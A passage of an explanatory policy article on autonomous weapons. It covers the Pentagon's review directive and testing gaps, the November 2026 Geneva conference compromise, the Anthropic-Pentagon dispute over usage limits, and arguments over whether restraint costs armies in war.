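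The directive also gives no maximum error rate. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't state any. It sensibly ties the standard of testing to the harm an unintended engagement could do, but outsiders can't check whether officials demanded enough evidence for a particular weapon.

The officials also depend on others to produce that evidence. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports. Four of the ten project officials the congressional auditors surveyed said their project's requirements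 did not match those guidelines.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, about three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for reliable, robust and controllable AI and rigorous testing, and tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A new directive could follow the memorandum and be stricter or looser than the old one, depending on which barriers officials consider unnecessary.

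A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. According to a summary from Gallego's office, he asked, among other things, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

Congress may limit the Pentagon's freedom to change the procedure. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would write the review into law and require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and end an attack. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help show how often operators stop wrongful attacks. Liang describes the House version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon, and says it is uncertain whether the Senate's text will become law.

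### What states agreed in Geneva

No treaty yet turns the ICRC's two proposed bans into specific rules for autonomous weapons. States had a chance to start negotiating one in Geneva in November 2026, at a five-yearly conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover mines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

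The main positions before and during the conference were far apart:

- The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Israel had indicated that it would too. Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.
- At least 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a strict timetable for agreeing binding rules.
- Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

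China has taken a narrower position than most treaty supporters. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 countries that wanted new law, but noted that China wanted to restrict only the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave states free to develop them. The article also blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations at the previous conference.

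Opponents of new rules argue mainly that existing law is adequate, because it already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, but replies that states disagree about what it requires of autonomous weapons, so a designer in one country may consider something normal that is treated as forbidden in another.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "develop", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The agreement imposes no new limits on any weapon. The UN's disarmament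 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The number of countries that support a treaty is a poor guide to its prospects, because the convention works by consensus and a single determined state can block a proposal. Stop Killer Robots says that more than 95 countries backed a treaty at the conference, and 163 had supported a UN resolution in October that called for negotiating an instrument.

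Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. According to WGCU, the United States never joined that ban but gradually stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile. The ICRC credits the ban with a vast decrease in mine victims. But in 2025, five European countries that border Russia announced that they would leave the treaty. Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check, since a drone's list of targets exists only in software.

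### Can a supplier set the limits?

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred its Claude models from use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this label as a protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

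Anthropic based its limit on weapons on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put troops and civilians at risk, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical for national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

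The Pentagon's reasons concern authority. In the statement NOTUS quotes, it places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command. The June memorandum adds that no company should be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The CSIS analysis argues that the military should own its main software for autonomous warfare so that a chief executive can't take it away. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation two to one.

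Amodei's argument is about how well the models work, while the Pentagon's is about who decides, so neither side rebuts the other. An official could accept that Claude is too unreliable for a weapon and still insist that the decision belongs to the government. Allowing "any lawful use" doesn't resolve the dispute either, because a system can fail even when its intended use is lawful.

The Pentagon's position is strongest for weapons already in service. If a company could switch off a ship's missile defence remotely, the ship would have one more way to fail, and an enemy who broke into the company's network might be able to switch it off too. A contract term that rules out a purpose before the sale creates no such danger, because it gives the company no control over the weapon, just as stating a maximum speed gives a tyre manufacturer no control over the car. The government also remains free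 to buy another product.

That choice may become less useful if suppliers learn not to object. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, discusses this rule, which observers largely consider a response to the Anthropic dispute. The rule could discourage a company from admitting that its model is unfit for some task, which the reviewing officials need to know.

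OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic refused. The agreement keeps a person in control of weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The current directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this limit may add little to the government's existing rules. OpenAI also keeps its models in data centres and off the weapons. Transformer points out that a model in a data centre could still help with most of the decisions that lead up to an attack.

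### Does restraint lose wars?

People who want fewer restrictions argue that they put an army at too great a disadvantage when its enemy has none. Jamming can disable drones that need a pilot, and incoming missiles can leave people no time to think. Advocates also say that more soldiers die with each month of caution, and that a country that loses the war can't protect its own civilians from the occupier. An enemy that uses autonomous weapons also learns from every battle. According to the CSIS analysis, "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", and the United States can't learn as fast as Russia by deliberating.

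CSIS's own evidence gives less support to loosening the standards. CSIS says Russia is already using fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but it also says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and Russia has come closest. It blames the American lag mainly on fragmented software and grand plans that take years to reach the troops, not on safety reviews. It recommends experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, where the United States controls the surroundings. An army could do that and still refuse to field a weapon until it meets the standards.

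The usual reply is that unreliable weapons also harm their users. Suppose, for example, that under heavy jamming 100 piloted drones destroy only 40 enemy vehicles, while 100 autonomous drones hit 80 vehicles, whether friendly or enemy. If the army considers losing one of its own vehicles 10 times as important as destroying an enemy one, the autonomous drones are better only if fewer than about 4.5% of their hits are on friendly vehicles. The army therefore has a strong reason of its own to test the drones.

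The actual harm from friendly fire is probably greater, because it destroys trust. After the Patriot attacked friendly aircraft twice in 2003, killing three people, the Army lost the use of the weapon. Gallego also asked whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against American bases.

Now suppose the drones never hit friendly vehicles and all their mistaken hits are on civilian lorries. An army that counted only military results would prefer the autonomous drones until half of their hits were on lorries, since they would still destroy at least 40 enemy vehicles. Harm to its reputation might deter it, but some governments don't seem to care about that. Russia has been aiming autonomous drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, so more reliable drones would only have helped it hit them.

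Self-interest may push armies to prevent friendly fire, but it gives much weaker protection to civilians on the other side. Those civilians depend more on standards that an army adopts voluntarily or that other states persuade it to accept. Such standards are harder to establish in an arms race. Transformer compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side keeps building because it doesn't trust the other to stop.

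The case for restraint also depends on the weapon. None of the four standards would stop the ship from defending itself in open water, so applying them there has little military downside. Near the town, requiring foreseeability could deprive the army of a real advantage if jamming rules out piloted drones. Supporters of that standard have to argue openly that the loss is justified to avoid sending a weapon to choose among vehicles that might be full of refugees.

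Military planners are moving ahead before states settle the question. A Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 orders a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The experts in Geneva won't recommend until 2028 whether their instrument should be binding.
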